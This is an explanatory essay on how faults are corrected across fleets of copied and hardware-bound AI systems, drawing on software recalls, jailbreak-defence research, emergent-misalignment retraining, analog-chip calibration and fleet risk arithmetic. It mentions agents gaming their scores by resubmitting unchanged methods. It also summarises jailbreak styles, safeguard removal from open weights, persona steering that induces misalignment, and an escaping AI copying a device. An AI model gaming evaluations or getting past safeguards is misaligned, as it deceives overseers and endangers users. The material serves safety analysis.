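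The cause was a small mismatch that several layers of testing missed. One part of the software expected 21 pieces of information, but another part supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the tests and the first few real updates of this kind allowed any value in the 21st position, so the software never checked it. The July update was the first to require a particular value there. Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing value.

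A language model on a developer's servers would be easier to recover, because the developer could restart the servers with the old weights. AI in robots, cars or home devices is at greater risk. If an update made a robot fail before it could connect to the network, the manufacturer could not send it the corrected weights.

### Copies that stay behind

Some customers choose to keep an older version. CrowdStrike let its customers stay one or two versions behind on its main program, so that other people would find the faults in a new release first. This gave them little protection in July 2024, because they couldn't delay the rapid updates to detection settings, and one of those updates crashed every version of the program released since February.

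Companies that have built products around a particular AI model have similar reasons to keep it. The developer can patch the old model too, but it has to test that patch separately, because the two versions have different weights and may respond differently to the same training. Each version kept in service adds to this work. The developer could instead withdraw old versions, though the protests over GPT-4o suggest some customers would object.

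Nobody can force a patch onto weights that other people hold. Once a developer releases a model's weights for anyone to download, it can publish a corrected version, but the old files will still work. *Beyond the binary*, a report from the policy institute CFG, concludes that nobody can contain these open-weight models after release, and that other people can retrain them to get past their built-in safeguards. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, finds that misuse of open-weight models is particularly hard to prevent and trace, according to a summary by IISD, a think tank on sustainable development.

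How much this matters depends on the fault. If a downloaded model sometimes gives the wrong dose of a medicine, most users will want the correction and will install it when they hear about it. But if the model helps people make weapons, anyone who wants that help will keep the old version, and a thief who stole the weights could do the same. According to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), open-weight models lag less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A developer that removes a dangerous ability from its best model may therefore have only a few months before people can download another model that has it.

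### Four ways to change what an AI does

Suppose a hardware shop's AI assistant refuses to explain how to break into a neighbour's house, but explains it when someone asks in verse. The developer has four main ways to fix this.

1. It can change the prompt, by adding a standing instruction to refuse such requests in any form. This takes minutes, and OpenAI began this way with GPT-4o's flattery. The weights stay the same, so the assistant may still misread the instruction or ignore it.
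2. It can add a filter, a separate program that reads each request or answer and blocks the dangerous ones. The assistant could still explain how to break in, but the customer wouldn't see the explanation.
3. It can train the model further, with examples of refusing burglars' poems and answering harmless ones. This changes the weights, so the correction goes wherever they go. It may also change how the assistant answers questions that have nothing to do with poems or burglary.
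4. It can replace the weights, either by rolling back or by moving customers to a newer version, which also brings every other difference between the two versions.

Someone who has downloaded the weights can avoid the prompt and the filter by not using them. Further training is harder to avoid, though a determined person can reverse it by training the model again. A developer that plans to release weights therefore has to rely mostly on the slower kinds of patch and finish them before the release.

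### Blocking a kind of attack after seeing it once

A jailbreak is a prompt, like the burglar's poem, that gets a model to do something it would normally refuse. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) point out in *Rapid Response* that even the best defences have failed within hours of release, so they tried to make recovery faster. A developer would watch for successful jailbreaks and, after seeing one, block all similar prompts.

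Peng and colleagues used six kinds of attack. One involved leading the model towards a forbidden subject over several messages, for example, and another involved writing the request in code. The defender saw one successful example of each kind. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, asking for other harmful things in the same style. Peng and colleagues then trained a filter on the imitations and on ordinary, harmless requests.

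Averaged over three models, the filter reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by 99.6%. It reduced the success rate of variants it hadn't seen by 93.6%. In the coded attack, for example, the filter learned from simple letter and number codes and was then tested on Morse code. If 1,000 attacks of each sort would have succeeded without the filter, about 4 of the familiar ones and 64 of the variants would still succeed.

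Peng and colleagues tested four other defences. One blocked requests that matched certain text patterns. It did well against familiar attacks but much worse against variants, presumably because a small change in wording is enough to avoid a match. All five defences made the system refuse more harmless requests, but the trained filter caused the smallest increase.

This is good evidence that one fix can protect every copy on a developer's servers against a whole class of attacks. But the experiment used models from 2024 and assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak soon after it happened. The first attack also gets through, and a fix may come too late if the model has already revealed something dangerous. More recent tests show that attackers can still succeed by trying repeatedly. The 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* says that sophisticated attackers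 get past safeguards about half the time if they have ten attempts. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, each would have about a 7% chance, which might look acceptable to a developer that tested each attack once.

### Training a fault out again

To remove a fault from the model itself, developers usually have to change its weights, which sometimes takes very little training. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, studies emergent misalignment, in which a model learns a narrow bad habit and then misbehaves much more widely. The researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code, and it began to give malicious answers on other subjects too. They then trained this faulty model on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1% of its answers in the main test were still misaligned, and the researchers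 considered that remaining case ambiguous. They count this as 120 examples, though 35 steps of four would make 140. Both figures are about 2% of the number of examples that caused the problem.

Correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. But the model trained on it still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code. The health examples had apparently stopped the bad behaviour from spreading but left more of the habit of writing insecure code. On a wider set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became less common, but some were still above their original level after 180 training steps. The researchers warn that their result applies to this type of misalignment and doesn't show that light training can cure every fault.

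Their experiments also suggest that a perfect test score can be misleading. They found a pattern of activity inside the model that they call the "toxic persona" because it is strongest when the model reads speech by morally questionable characters. When they mixed good and bad training data, as little as 5% bad data strengthened this pattern while the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. A patched model could presumably also score 0% while remaining somewhat misaligned. Developers who can see inside the model should therefore check such patterns as well as its answers.

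They may also be able to use these patterns as a patch. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) studied four open-weight models and found that weakening a single pattern in a misaligned model while it was running reduced its misbehaviour to near-normal rates. Strengthening one in a normal model produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, so anyone with access to the model's internal activity could use the same technique to do harm.

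It is less clear how long such remedies last if training continues. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes two attempts to keep a model from developing a bad persona during training by penalising the internal patterns that go with it. In one, the model had got round the penalty by its second pass through the data. In the other, it learned the same trait using different patterns. The paper's own method blocks the patterns completely, and the persona didn't return during a second pass. That is encouraging, but a commercial model may go through far more training after a patch.

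Further training can damage a model even when the examples are harmless. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI's researchers trained GPT-4o on ordinary text written by people, and within five to ten steps it became slightly incoherent and misaligned. An internal version of GPT-4o already sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't mentioned it, and training on harmless human-written data made it do this more often.

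### Ten faults and what their fixes cost

OpenAI's researchers had created their fault deliberately and knew which data would reverse it. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten faults that models already had, including sycophancy, deception and vulnerability to jailbreaks. Five AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a way to train a small open-weight model, trained it for about half an hour, saw how it scored on three to five tests of the fault, and tried again.

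The score measured the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect one that training had closed. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results and takes a root. A method that closed 20% of the gap on each of three tests scored 20%, while one that closed 40% on two tests and nothing on the third scored zero. This discouraged agents from improving results on one test at the expense of the others.

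For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents did better than experienced human researchers on the seven faults for which the researchers had proposed a method, but the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents could try about 150 ideas. Chen and colleagues caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method and hoping for a luckier score.

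These patches reduced the faults, but none came close to removing all ten. For sycophancy, the best method closed 26% of the gap. Chen and colleagues also had another AI hold difficult conversations with the patched models and rate their worst behaviour from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in a document or web page, the best method reduced the rating from 8.7 to 2.1. For deception, the rating fell only from 7.5 to 5.7.

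Every winning method also lowered its model's score for following instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the ten faults. The fix for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) lowered the school mathematics score by 10 points. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that failed a check for damage to general abilities, but with only 200 or 300 questions per subject, the check could miss a drop of about 11 points. Any one of the declines in following instructions could therefore be chance. But if rises and falls were equally likely, the probability of ten declines out of ten would be 1 in 1,024. The ten results aren't fully independent, since some of the fixes started from the same model, but the pattern still looks real.

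The easiest way to make a model look safer is to make it refuse more. In a week-long experiment on a larger model, the agents tried to reduce ten faults at once and submitted 340 versions that Chen and colleagues could score. The checks rejected 73 of these, 69 of which refused too many harmless requests. The highest-scoring version, with 48 points, was rejected, while the best one that passed scored 21.6. A developer that measured only safety would therefore have released the assistant that refused the most. Fixing one fault seldom made another much worse, and the check for that rejected only two versions, so the main trade-off was between safety and helpfulness.

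A patch can also fit its test too closely. When the agents working on prompt injection could see their score on only one test, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. Of two other tests of the same fault, it closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model 12% worse on the other.

Chen and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early checkpoint of the more capable Opus 4.8 to correct. After training on about 2,400 examples, the checkpoint scored 65% on alignment, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full training. This suggests that small patches can make a large difference to leading models too. But the score came from the same kind of audit that Sonnet was optimizing for, so some of the gain may not carry over to real use. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether any of their fixes survive extensive later training on other tasks.

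All ten faults already had good tests. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues worry about faults that people find hard to judge. For such faults, AIs doing the research could produce a convincing fix with errors that neither people nor AIs notice, so developers would wrongly believe they had succeeded. Copying would then send the same flawed fix to the whole fleet.

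### Updates that arrived while the fault continued

Tesla's recall update spread quickly, reaching about 90% of the cars by April 2024, but by then NHTSA had opened an inquiry into whether it worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes that prompted concern. Part of the remedy took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it. In one NHTSA test, inspectors covered the camera in the car and found no difference in when the old and new software began warning the driver, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

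The update may have prevented other crashes, so twenty among 1.8 million cars don't show that it was useless. NHTSA's document dates from the start of the inquiry and contains no verdict. But the fault was partly in how people used the system. The update made warnings more prominent and could suspend drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. According to the recall notice, as quoted by Teslarati, the additional controls would depend on the car's hardware. The recall therefore didn't protect every car equally, and even where the software was identical, its effect depended on the driver.

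Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had more control over its fleet. In autumn 2025 its cars kept passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that Waymo's recall covered software from the 20 August release onwards, which suggests that an earlier update had introduced the fault. Waymo installed new software on all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November, weeks before it filed the recall. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

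The school district in Austin, Texas, was not convinced. It had recorded 19 incidents, and its lawyer wrote that five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November assuring the district that updates were in place, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the new software, but The Washington Times (2025) reports that school officials pointed to at least three incidents after the whole fleet had it.

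Two more incidents followed in January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the one on 12 January. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so Waymo could be right that its cars do better than human drivers. The driving software had correctly stopped the car at first, and changing the software alone would not have corrected the assistant's answer. As of March 2026, NTSB was still investigating.

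Tesla, Waymo, Airbus and CrowdStrike were probably changing mostly ordinary software, written by people who could say what each line should do. Retraining a neural network is less predictable, so AI developers have more reason to doubt that a patch worked on every copy it reached.

### The price of a staged rollout

A staged rollout can reveal a bad patch before the whole fleet has it. After its 2024 failure, CrowdStrike began sending new detection settings to a small group of computers first, then to larger and larger groups, pausing between stages to check for crashes and false alarms. It also let customers choose when to receive the updates. But during a staged rollout, the machines that haven't yet received the patch still have the fault it was meant to fix.

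Suppose an operator runs 10,000 copies of an assistant, and a known fault makes one copy in 1,000 give a harmful answer each day. The operator has a patch, but it has a 2% chance of being defective. If it is, every copy that receives it will give one harmful answer before the operator can withdraw it. Sending the patch to every copy at once would therefore cause an expected 200 harmful answers (0.02 × 10,000). If the operator tries it on 100 copies for a week first, the expected number from a defect falls to 2, but the other 9,900 copies give about 69 harmful answers from the original fault during that week. The total is about 71, so the staged rollout is safer.

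If the old fault were ten times as common, the week's delay would cost about 693 harmful answers, and the operator should release the patch at once or shorten the trial. Waiting is worthwhile when

*p* × *H* > *h* × *d*

where *p* is the chance that the patch is defective, *H* is the harm a defective patch would do on each copy, *h* is the harm the old fault does on each copy per day, and *d* is the number of days' delay. In the first case this compares 0.02 with 0.007, and in the second 0.02 with 0.07. The size of the first group makes no difference to the choice, as long as it is large enough to reveal a defect. Delay costs more if attackers can exploit the fault, because news of a patch may tell them what to try on the copies that don't have it.

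Releasing an update to a small group first catches some defects much better than others. CrowdStrike's update crashed computers almost immediately, so a trial on 1% of them would have crashed about 85,000 instead of 8.5 million. But Waymo's whole Austin fleet had 19 reported incidents in several months. A trial on 1% of the cars would most likely have had none, and Waymo would have gone on to update the rest.

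Operators can reduce the risk of waiting by sending everyone a quick patch while they test a slower one. For example, a filter could protect the whole fleet while a retrained model goes out in stages. But quick patches need testing too. Before July 2024, CrowdStrike released new versions of its main program in stages but sent its rapid updates to everyone at once, and one of those updates crashed the computers that month.

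## What it takes to correct hardware-bound machines one at a time

Even in a staged rollout, an operator eventually sends every machine the same patch. With hardware-bound AI that may be impossible, because a change that fixes one device can be wrong for another. Each device then needs its own correction and test. How much work this takes depends on why the devices differ, since engineers can measure and cancel some differences but not others.

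### Why the same settings behave differently on two devices

One well-studied kind of analog hardware does its arithmetic inside the memory that holds the weights. Each weight is stored as the conductance of a memory cell, which measures how easily current flows through it (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025, *Analog Foundation Models*). The cells form a grid. The chip applies the inputs as voltages to the rows, and each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance. The currents in each column add up to the weighted sum of the inputs.

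With voltages of 2 and 4 on cells with conductances of 0.5 and 0.25, each cell passes a current of 1 and the column delivers a total of 2, the same output as the digital neuron.

But nobody can set a conductance exactly. *Training and Operation of an Integrated Neuromorphic Network Based on Metal-Oxide Memristors* (2014) gives one reason. A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the voltages it has received. It holds its value in the positions of tiny gaps in the material. Differences in position matter even at the scale of single atoms, and manufacturers at the time found it hard to make two devices alike.

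Engineers avoid much of this by writing a value, reading it back and adjusting the cell until it is close enough. A small writing error remains. Afterwards, electrical noise makes every reading slightly different, temperature shifts the conductance, and in some materials the conductance falls over weeks.

For a single cell, all this comes to

*s*(*t*) = *w* + *f* + *r* + *g*(*t*)

where *s*(*t*) is the value the chip gets from the cell at time *t*, and *w* is the value the engineers wanted. The fixed error *f* comes from how this particular device was built, *r* is random error from writing and reading, and *g*(*t*) is drift, which starts at zero and tends to grow. Two devices can have the same *w* and differ in everything else.

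The combined effect can be large. *Noisy Machines* (2020) cites a small network that scored 91.7% on digital hardware but only 76.7% on an analog chip that computes with light.

### What calibration can remove

Suppose a manufacturing fault makes every conductance in a column 4% too high, so the column delivers 2.08 instead of 2. An engineer who measures this error once can correct it for any input by dividing every later output by 1.04. This kind of calibration, which uses one scale and one offset for each output, removes most of *f*.

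It can't do the same for *r*. Suppose writing errors leave the cells at 0.52 and 0.24. Inputs of 2 and 4 still give 2, because the two errors cancel. Inputs of 4 and 2 should give 2.5 but give 2.56. No single adjustment to the column's output can make both answers right. An engineer who tested only the first pair would find nothing wrong.

Writing the weights again produces new random errors, so a technician who rolls a chip back to last month's weights restores *w* but not the random errors *r* from last month. The restored machine therefore has slightly different weights from the one that passed last month's tests. Reading noise is worse, since it changes each time the chip computes.

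Recalibration can correct drift for a while. If both cells have lost 10% of their conductance, dividing the output by 0.9 corrects it, though someone will have to measure again next month. If one cell has lost 10% and the other 2%, no single scale factor will correct both. Momeni and colleagues say the need for stability is arguably one of the most significant challenges for using physical networks in the real world.

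More precise circuits would reduce all these errors, but Büchel and colleagues warn that the power and chip area needed rise exponentially with precision. A manufacturer that greatly increased precision would lose much of the energy saving that made analog hardware attractive. The researchers conclude that engineers need to both calibrate the chip and train the network to tolerate the remaining errors.

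### Training with the device in the loop

The most direct way to deal with a device's peculiarities is to train on the device itself. Wright, Onodera and colleagues (2021), in *Deep physical neural networks enabled by a backpropagation algorithm*, combined a real device with a digital model of it. For each training example they

1. sent the input and the current settings through the device
2. measured the output and compared it with the right answer
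3. used the digital model to estimate how each setting had contributed to the error
4. adjusted the settings and repeated the process.

The digital model doesn't have to be accurate, because it only has to indicate roughly which way to move each setting. The error itself is measured on the device.

One of their devices told spoken vowels apart by passing laser pulses through a crystal. It had five layers and about 250 physical settings. When the researchers used the device itself during training, it reached 93% accuracy. When they trained only in simulation and then transferred the settings, it never got above about 40%. The simulation was very accurate and included the device's noise, but small mismatches between it and the device built up from layer to layer.

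The method also worked on very different hardware. In recognising handwritten digits, a vibrating metal plate reached 87% accuracy, a transistor circuit 93%, and a system combining the laser with digital layers 97%. The digital layers reached roughly 90% without the laser, so the laser accounts for only part of the combined system's score.

These results show that engineers can fit a network to hardware they understand imperfectly. They also show that a correction worked out in simulation may be of little use until someone tests it on the device. An operator with a thousand such lasers would have to run the training a thousand times, or at least check that the settings from one laser worked on the others.

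Momeni and colleagues point out that training can be slow if the device's settings change slowly. It can be slower still without a digital model. In that case, engineers can change one weight at a time and see whether the error goes up or down. With this method, a device with a million weights needs about a million trials for each update, which takes about 17 minutes at a thousand trials a second. Faster methods change all the weights at once, but they give rougher estimates of how each weight affects the error.

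Retraining can also do damage, because networks that learn from new data tend to overwrite what they learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Developers of a copyable model can return to the checkpoint after a bad attempt. If nobody can save a device's state, the original is lost and the next attempt has to start from the damaged version. This seems a more serious drawback than the time each attempt takes, because it gives the owner a reason to put off a correction that might go wrong.

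### Retraining only a small part

Engineers can reduce this risk by leaving most of the device unchanged. In low-rank adaptation, they keep the main weights fixed and train a small addition to them. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million main weights. The addition is the product of two thin grids of weights, which might be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together these grids have 65,536 weights, about 0.4% of the number of main weights.

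*Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) uses such additions to adapt a language model both to a new task and to the errors of analog hardware. An analog cell has a limited number of levels. If the levels are 0.01 apart and a training step requires a change of 0.002, rounding may erase the change. The method adds up small changes until they are large enough to move the cell, so five such steps would move it one level. In experiments with two Llama models, the larger with 8 billion weights, the method improved predictions across several noisy settings.

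*Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports results for another version of the idea. An 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 78.91% on a test of common sense without noise, and 76.21% under the simulated errors of phase-change memory before any drift. With generic noise, it scored 75.34% at a noise level of 4% but only 67.71% at 6.7%, even though it had been trained at that level.

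If the addition runs on an ordinary digital processor, the operator can save it, roll it back and send it to other machines. That makes part of a hardware-bound AI copyable, and it may be the part that matters most for corrections. But the addition only counteracts the fault, which remains in the main weights. Removing the addition brings the fault back, and if the main weights drift, the addition may stop cancelling it.

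### Training one model to tolerate every device

Büchel and colleagues wanted to avoid training each device separately. They further trained two small language models on a digital computer while adding random errors to the weights. They also clipped unusually large weights, which let the other weights use more of each cell's range and made the noise smaller by comparison. Clipping helped more than adding errors did.

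They then tested the models ten times, each time drawing a new set of errors that matched measurements from a 64-core IBM chip. Drawing a new set is roughly like writing the same file to another chip. These are the results for Phi-3-mini, the larger model.

| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, average of nine tests | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Tolerant model, average of nine tests | 68.4% | 66.2% |
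| Original model, school mathematics | 79.9% | 58.5% (± 8.1) |
| Tolerant model, school mathematics | 76.2% | 71.4% (± 1.0) |

The figures after ± are standard deviations across the ten draws, and for a fleet they may matter more than the averages. The original model's skill at mathematics would vary a great deal from chip to chip, while the tolerant model's would be nearly the same on all of them. Testing the tolerant model on one chip would therefore be more informative about the rest, an advantage that had seemed exclusive to copyable AI.

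The training took about 230 hours on 96 older graphics chips, or some 22,000 chip-hours. That is a lot for a small model, but the developer only has to do it once, however many devices it sells. The main caveat is that Büchel and colleagues simulated the errors rather than running the models on analog chips. They also kept parts of the computation digital.

Changing the type of model may also help. Most language models write one token at a time and can't revise it, so an early mistake affects everything after it. A diffusion language model starts with a masked text and fills it in over several rounds, so it can leave uncertain words until later. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) took measurements on a cluster of 16 analog chips and found that diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise.

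Training on a real chip can also make a model tolerate differences between chips. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Bulk-Switching Memristor-based Compute-In-Memory Module for Deep Neural Network Training*, trained a small image-recognition network on a memristor chip to 97.73% accuracy. They say that models trained this way are inherently robust to hardware variations and can be moved to other chips without retraining. If that holds for larger networks, training on a device ties a model to it only when the training relies on the device's quirks.

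### Networks that adjust themselves

Some networks learn without a central processor to work out the changes. In a method called coupled learning, engineers build two copies of a network of adjustable resistors and give both the same input. One copy settles freely, while the engineers nudge the output of the other towards the right answer. Each resistor then adjusts according to the difference between its own voltage in the two copies, without any part of the network calculating the overall error. If the voltage across a resistor is higher in the free copy, it becomes slightly more conductive, which tends to lower that voltage next time.

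Momeni and colleagues describe laboratory prototypes of this kind and call them potentially scalable. Related designs have used external memory to hold the network's state between the two phases. But Momeni and colleagues think engineers must do without digital processing and external memory to get the full energy savings, which could be as much as 10,000-fold compared with training on graphics chips. Removing this equipment could make the network harder to keep safe, because engineers could also use it to inspect the network and save its state.

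An owner who wanted to correct such a network would have to show it the right answers and let it learn. Two networks taught the same answers could end up with different resistances, so a technician would have to confirm the correction by testing each network's behaviour rather than by comparing their settings.

Learning on the device does at least let each network compensate for its own flaws. *On-Chip Learning with Memristor-Based Neural Networks* (2024) found that it reduced accuracy by at most about 2%, but the networks had very simple tasks, such as telling the letter T from H.

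The whole field is still at roughly this stage. In the *Nature* version of their review (September 2025), Momeni and colleagues say that no method of training physical networks has yet matched the performance of the standard digital method on large models. The experiments mostly measure whether a device can learn a task. Removing one unwanted behavior from a device that already does many things well is a harder problem, and we can learn little about it from the accuracy figures for vowels and digits.

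### Living neurons

Living tissue comes closest to having no backup. Cortical Labs, an Australian company, grows neurons on chips that stimulate them and record their activity.

If a culture of neurons that has learned to steer a small vehicle begins to swerve left near walls, the engineers can change the software that turns the neurons' activity into steering, perhaps by adding a slight correction to the right near walls. That software is an ordinary file, so they can save and copy it. They can also try to retrain the neurons by stimulating them. But they have no list of connection strengths to edit, and the cells keep changing between training sessions, so last week's test result may no longer apply.

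If the culture dies, the engineers still have the software and whatever recordings they made. They can grow another culture and train it on the same course, but its cells will connect differently. It might never develop the swerve, or it might develop another fault that the old tests don't cover.

### A thousand machines and fifty stations

Suppose a company has 1,000 hardware-bound robots with the same fault, and each must be retrained and tested separately. This takes 12 hours per robot, and the company has 50 stations where it can be done. The robots go through in 20 rounds of 50, so the job takes 240 hours, or ten days. On average, a robot waits 114 hours for its turn, a little under five days.

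If the robots keep working while they wait and the fault makes one in 1,000 do harm each day, the company should expect about five harmful incidents before it finishes. It could prevent these incidents by switching off every robot at once, but it would lose 5,250 robot-days of work, compared with 500 if each robot stops only for its own 12 hours.

The order of correction also affects the total expected harm. If 100 of the robots work on children's wards and account for half of that harm, correcting them first reduces the total by about 42%.

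Ten days is fast compared with Tesla's Autopilot recall, in which a software update took about a year to reach 98% of the cars. But the robot fleet is much smaller. Correcting a fleet as large as Tesla's two million cars in ten days would take about 100,000 stations. Drift could also make repairs routine. If each robot needed retraining every 40 days, the company's 50 stations would be busy a quarter of the time even when nothing had gone wrong.

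The company could avoid the queue if the robots could retrain where they are. It would send all 1,000 the same lessons overnight, and they would finish in 12 hours. Testing would then be the bottleneck, since somebody would still have to find out what each robot had learned.

If one correction in 100 fails, about ten of the 1,000 robots stay faulty, whereas a patch for identical copies would tend to work on all of them or none. Sending ten robots back for another 12 hours costs very little, but first the company has to know which ten. If it tests only 50 robots after retraining, it has about a 60% chance of picking none of the ten and concluding that every correction worked. Even if it finds one, it won't know which others are faulty. If it tests every robot with a test that catches nine failures in ten, it should still expect to miss one.

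### Copying as a matter of degree

A third view is that copyable and hardware-bound AI differ mostly in cost and accuracy. Many analog devices are already programmed from a digital file, and an operator who keeps the file can write it to a new chip whenever the old one fails. The restored machine won't be identical, but Büchel and colleagues' results suggest it could be close enough for most work.

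Technicians may be able to read the weights even of a device that learned on its own. In a single column of cells, a technician can apply a voltage to one row at a time and read each weight from the output. Deeper networks are harder to read, but a designer could add connections at a few points between layers, where technicians could measure the activity and work out the weights one group at a time. These connections might take little energy or space.

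If engineers can write to a type of device but not read from it, they could also train a digital model to imitate the best device they have. They would need to train the model only once, and could then write its weights to all the other devices. On this view, people haven't worked out how to copy analog machines mainly because they have had little reason to try. If a trained device were worth millions, a modest research effort might be enough.

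This is persuasive for chips with separate cells and stable values, but much less so for living tissue or a physical system that engineers treat as a black box. It also suggests that manufacturers could choose how copyable to make a device. A manufacturer that wanted safer machines could include measuring points and a digital component for corrections, and accept somewhat higher energy use. It probably wouldn't do so if its customers were buying on price.

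The view weakens the case for hardware-bound AI as well as the case against it. If an owner can back up a device, a thief or an escaping AI might be able to copy it too.

### What an approximate copy can miss

An approximate copy may match the original on average and still differ in the rare cases that matter for safety. Büchel and colleagues found that the original Phi-3-mini refused 82% of harmful requests without noise, and 73.3% on average with simulated writing errors. With the errors, it also refused fewer harmless requests, so the noise seems to have made it more compliant in general, even though nobody had trained it to be less careful.

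The risk is clearer in the smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. It refused 77% of harmful requests without noise and an average of 79.1% with it, so the averages alone don't show any harm from copying. However, the standard deviation across the ten draws was 8.7 points. If the results follow a bell curve, about one chip in six would refuse less than 70.4%. The tolerant version did better, refusing 87.5% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, though it also refused about twice as many harmless requests as the original model had without noise.

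Copies made by imitation have a different weakness. The new machine learns from the situations in which its makers observed the old one, which may not include rare ones. A student that imitated one of Hubinger and colleagues' models but saw only prompts from 2023 might never learn to insert security holes. That would be good, but it would happen by chance, and the student could lose a safeguard in the same way. If a hospital robot has learned to stop when a patient pulls out a drip, a student that never sees this happen may not learn to stop.

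Each approximate copy therefore needs its own tests, and tests for rare faults take a long time. To be 95% confident that a machine fails in fewer than one case in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 relevant trials without a failure. At one trial a second, this takes a little over eight hours, most of the 12 hours a robot spends at its station. Identical digital copies running the same software can share one set of 30,000 trials, whereas 1,000 approximate copies need 30 million trials for the same confidence about each one. The company could save time by focusing on situations where earlier robots failed, but a robot with its own random errors may fail in different ones.

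## One shared fault against many separate ones

Hardware-bound machines take longer to correct and test than copies do, but they may be less likely to all go wrong together. A simple model of two fleets shows when this possible advantage is worth the extra work.

### Two fleets with the same average

Suppose a hospital group runs 10,000 delivery robots, and each training run has a 1% chance of leaving a serious fault in the AI. If all the robots run copies of one model, there is a 99% chance that all are sound and a 1% chance that all are faulty. If each robot has its own hardware-bound AI and the faults arise independently, an average of 100 robots will be faulty, with a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), so the number will usually be between 80 and 120. The chance that no robot is faulty is less than one in 10⁴³.

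Each fleet has an expected 100 faulty robots, so the average gives no reason to prefer either. The choice depends on how the harm grows with the number of robots that fail together. The table shows the expected harm under three rules for that growth, assuming for now that all the faulty robots fail at once.

| Harm when *k* robots fail together | Identical copies | Separate robots |
|---|---|---|
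| *k* (each failure adds the same harm) | 100 | 100 |
| *k*² (harm rises sharply) | 1,000,000 | about 10,100 |
| 1 if any robot fails, otherwise 0 | 0.01 | almost exactly 1 |

If harm grows with the square of the number of faulty robots, the separate fleet does about 99 times better. Harm might grow roughly this way with robots that deliver medicines, because nurses could cover for 100 missing robots but not for 10,000. If even one failure is intolerable, the copies do about 100 times better. An example is a willingness to tell people how to make a biological weapon. There is a 99% chance that none of the copies would do this, while the separate fleet will almost certainly include some robots that would.

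### How soon a failure gives warning

Faulty robots often won't all fail at once. Suppose the fault causes one failure per 10,000 operating hours, or about one every 14 months for a single robot. Ten thousand faulty copies together complete 10,000 operating hours every hour, so the first failure should come within about an hour. If the engineers then take a day to make and send out a fix, the fleet will have about 25 failures. There is only a 1% chance that the copies have the fault, so the expected number of failures is 0.25.

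In the separate fleet, the 100 faulty robots take about 100 hours to produce the first failure, which reveals one faulty robot and leaves 99 undiscovered. If the owner corrects each of the others only after it fails, about half will still be undiscovered after nine months, and the last will take nearly six years on average to fail, bringing the total to 100 failures.

The owner could instead retrain and test every robot after the first failure. With 50 stations and 12 hours per robot, as in the earlier example, this would take 100 days, and the fleet would have about 13 failures. That is far fewer than 100, but still about 50 times the expected number for the copies. The copies would lose their advantage only if their engineers needed more than about 54 days to produce a working fix.

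Early warning also weakens the argument that harm rises sharply as more robots fail together. With a fault like this one, the copies fail one at a time, about an hour apart, so nurses would only have to cover for a few robots. All 10,000 would fail together only if something set off the fault in every copy at once.

The copies' failures are probably also easier to recognise as a fault, because they happen once an hour with the same symptoms. One failure every four days, each in a different hospital, may look like bad luck.

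### What an audit can show

The owner of the copies can look for the fault by testing one copy before any robot starts work. The owner of the separate fleet has to test a sample. Suppose 300 robots pass a test that always finds the fault. If 1% of the fleet were faulty, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The owner can therefore be 95% confident that no more than about 1% are faulty, which could still be about 100 robots.

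Stronger assurances need much larger samples. The owner would have to test about 2,400 robots without finding a fault to be 95% confident that no more than ten are faulty, and 9,500 to have a 95% chance of finding a faulty robot if there were only one.

Real tests also miss faults. If a test catches nine faults in ten, testing one copy reduces the chance that the whole fleet has an undetected fault from 1% to 0.1%. If the robots are not copies, testing each one leaves about ten with undetected faults. The expected number of faulty robots is ten in both cases, but the copied fleet needs only one test, while the separate robots need 10,000.

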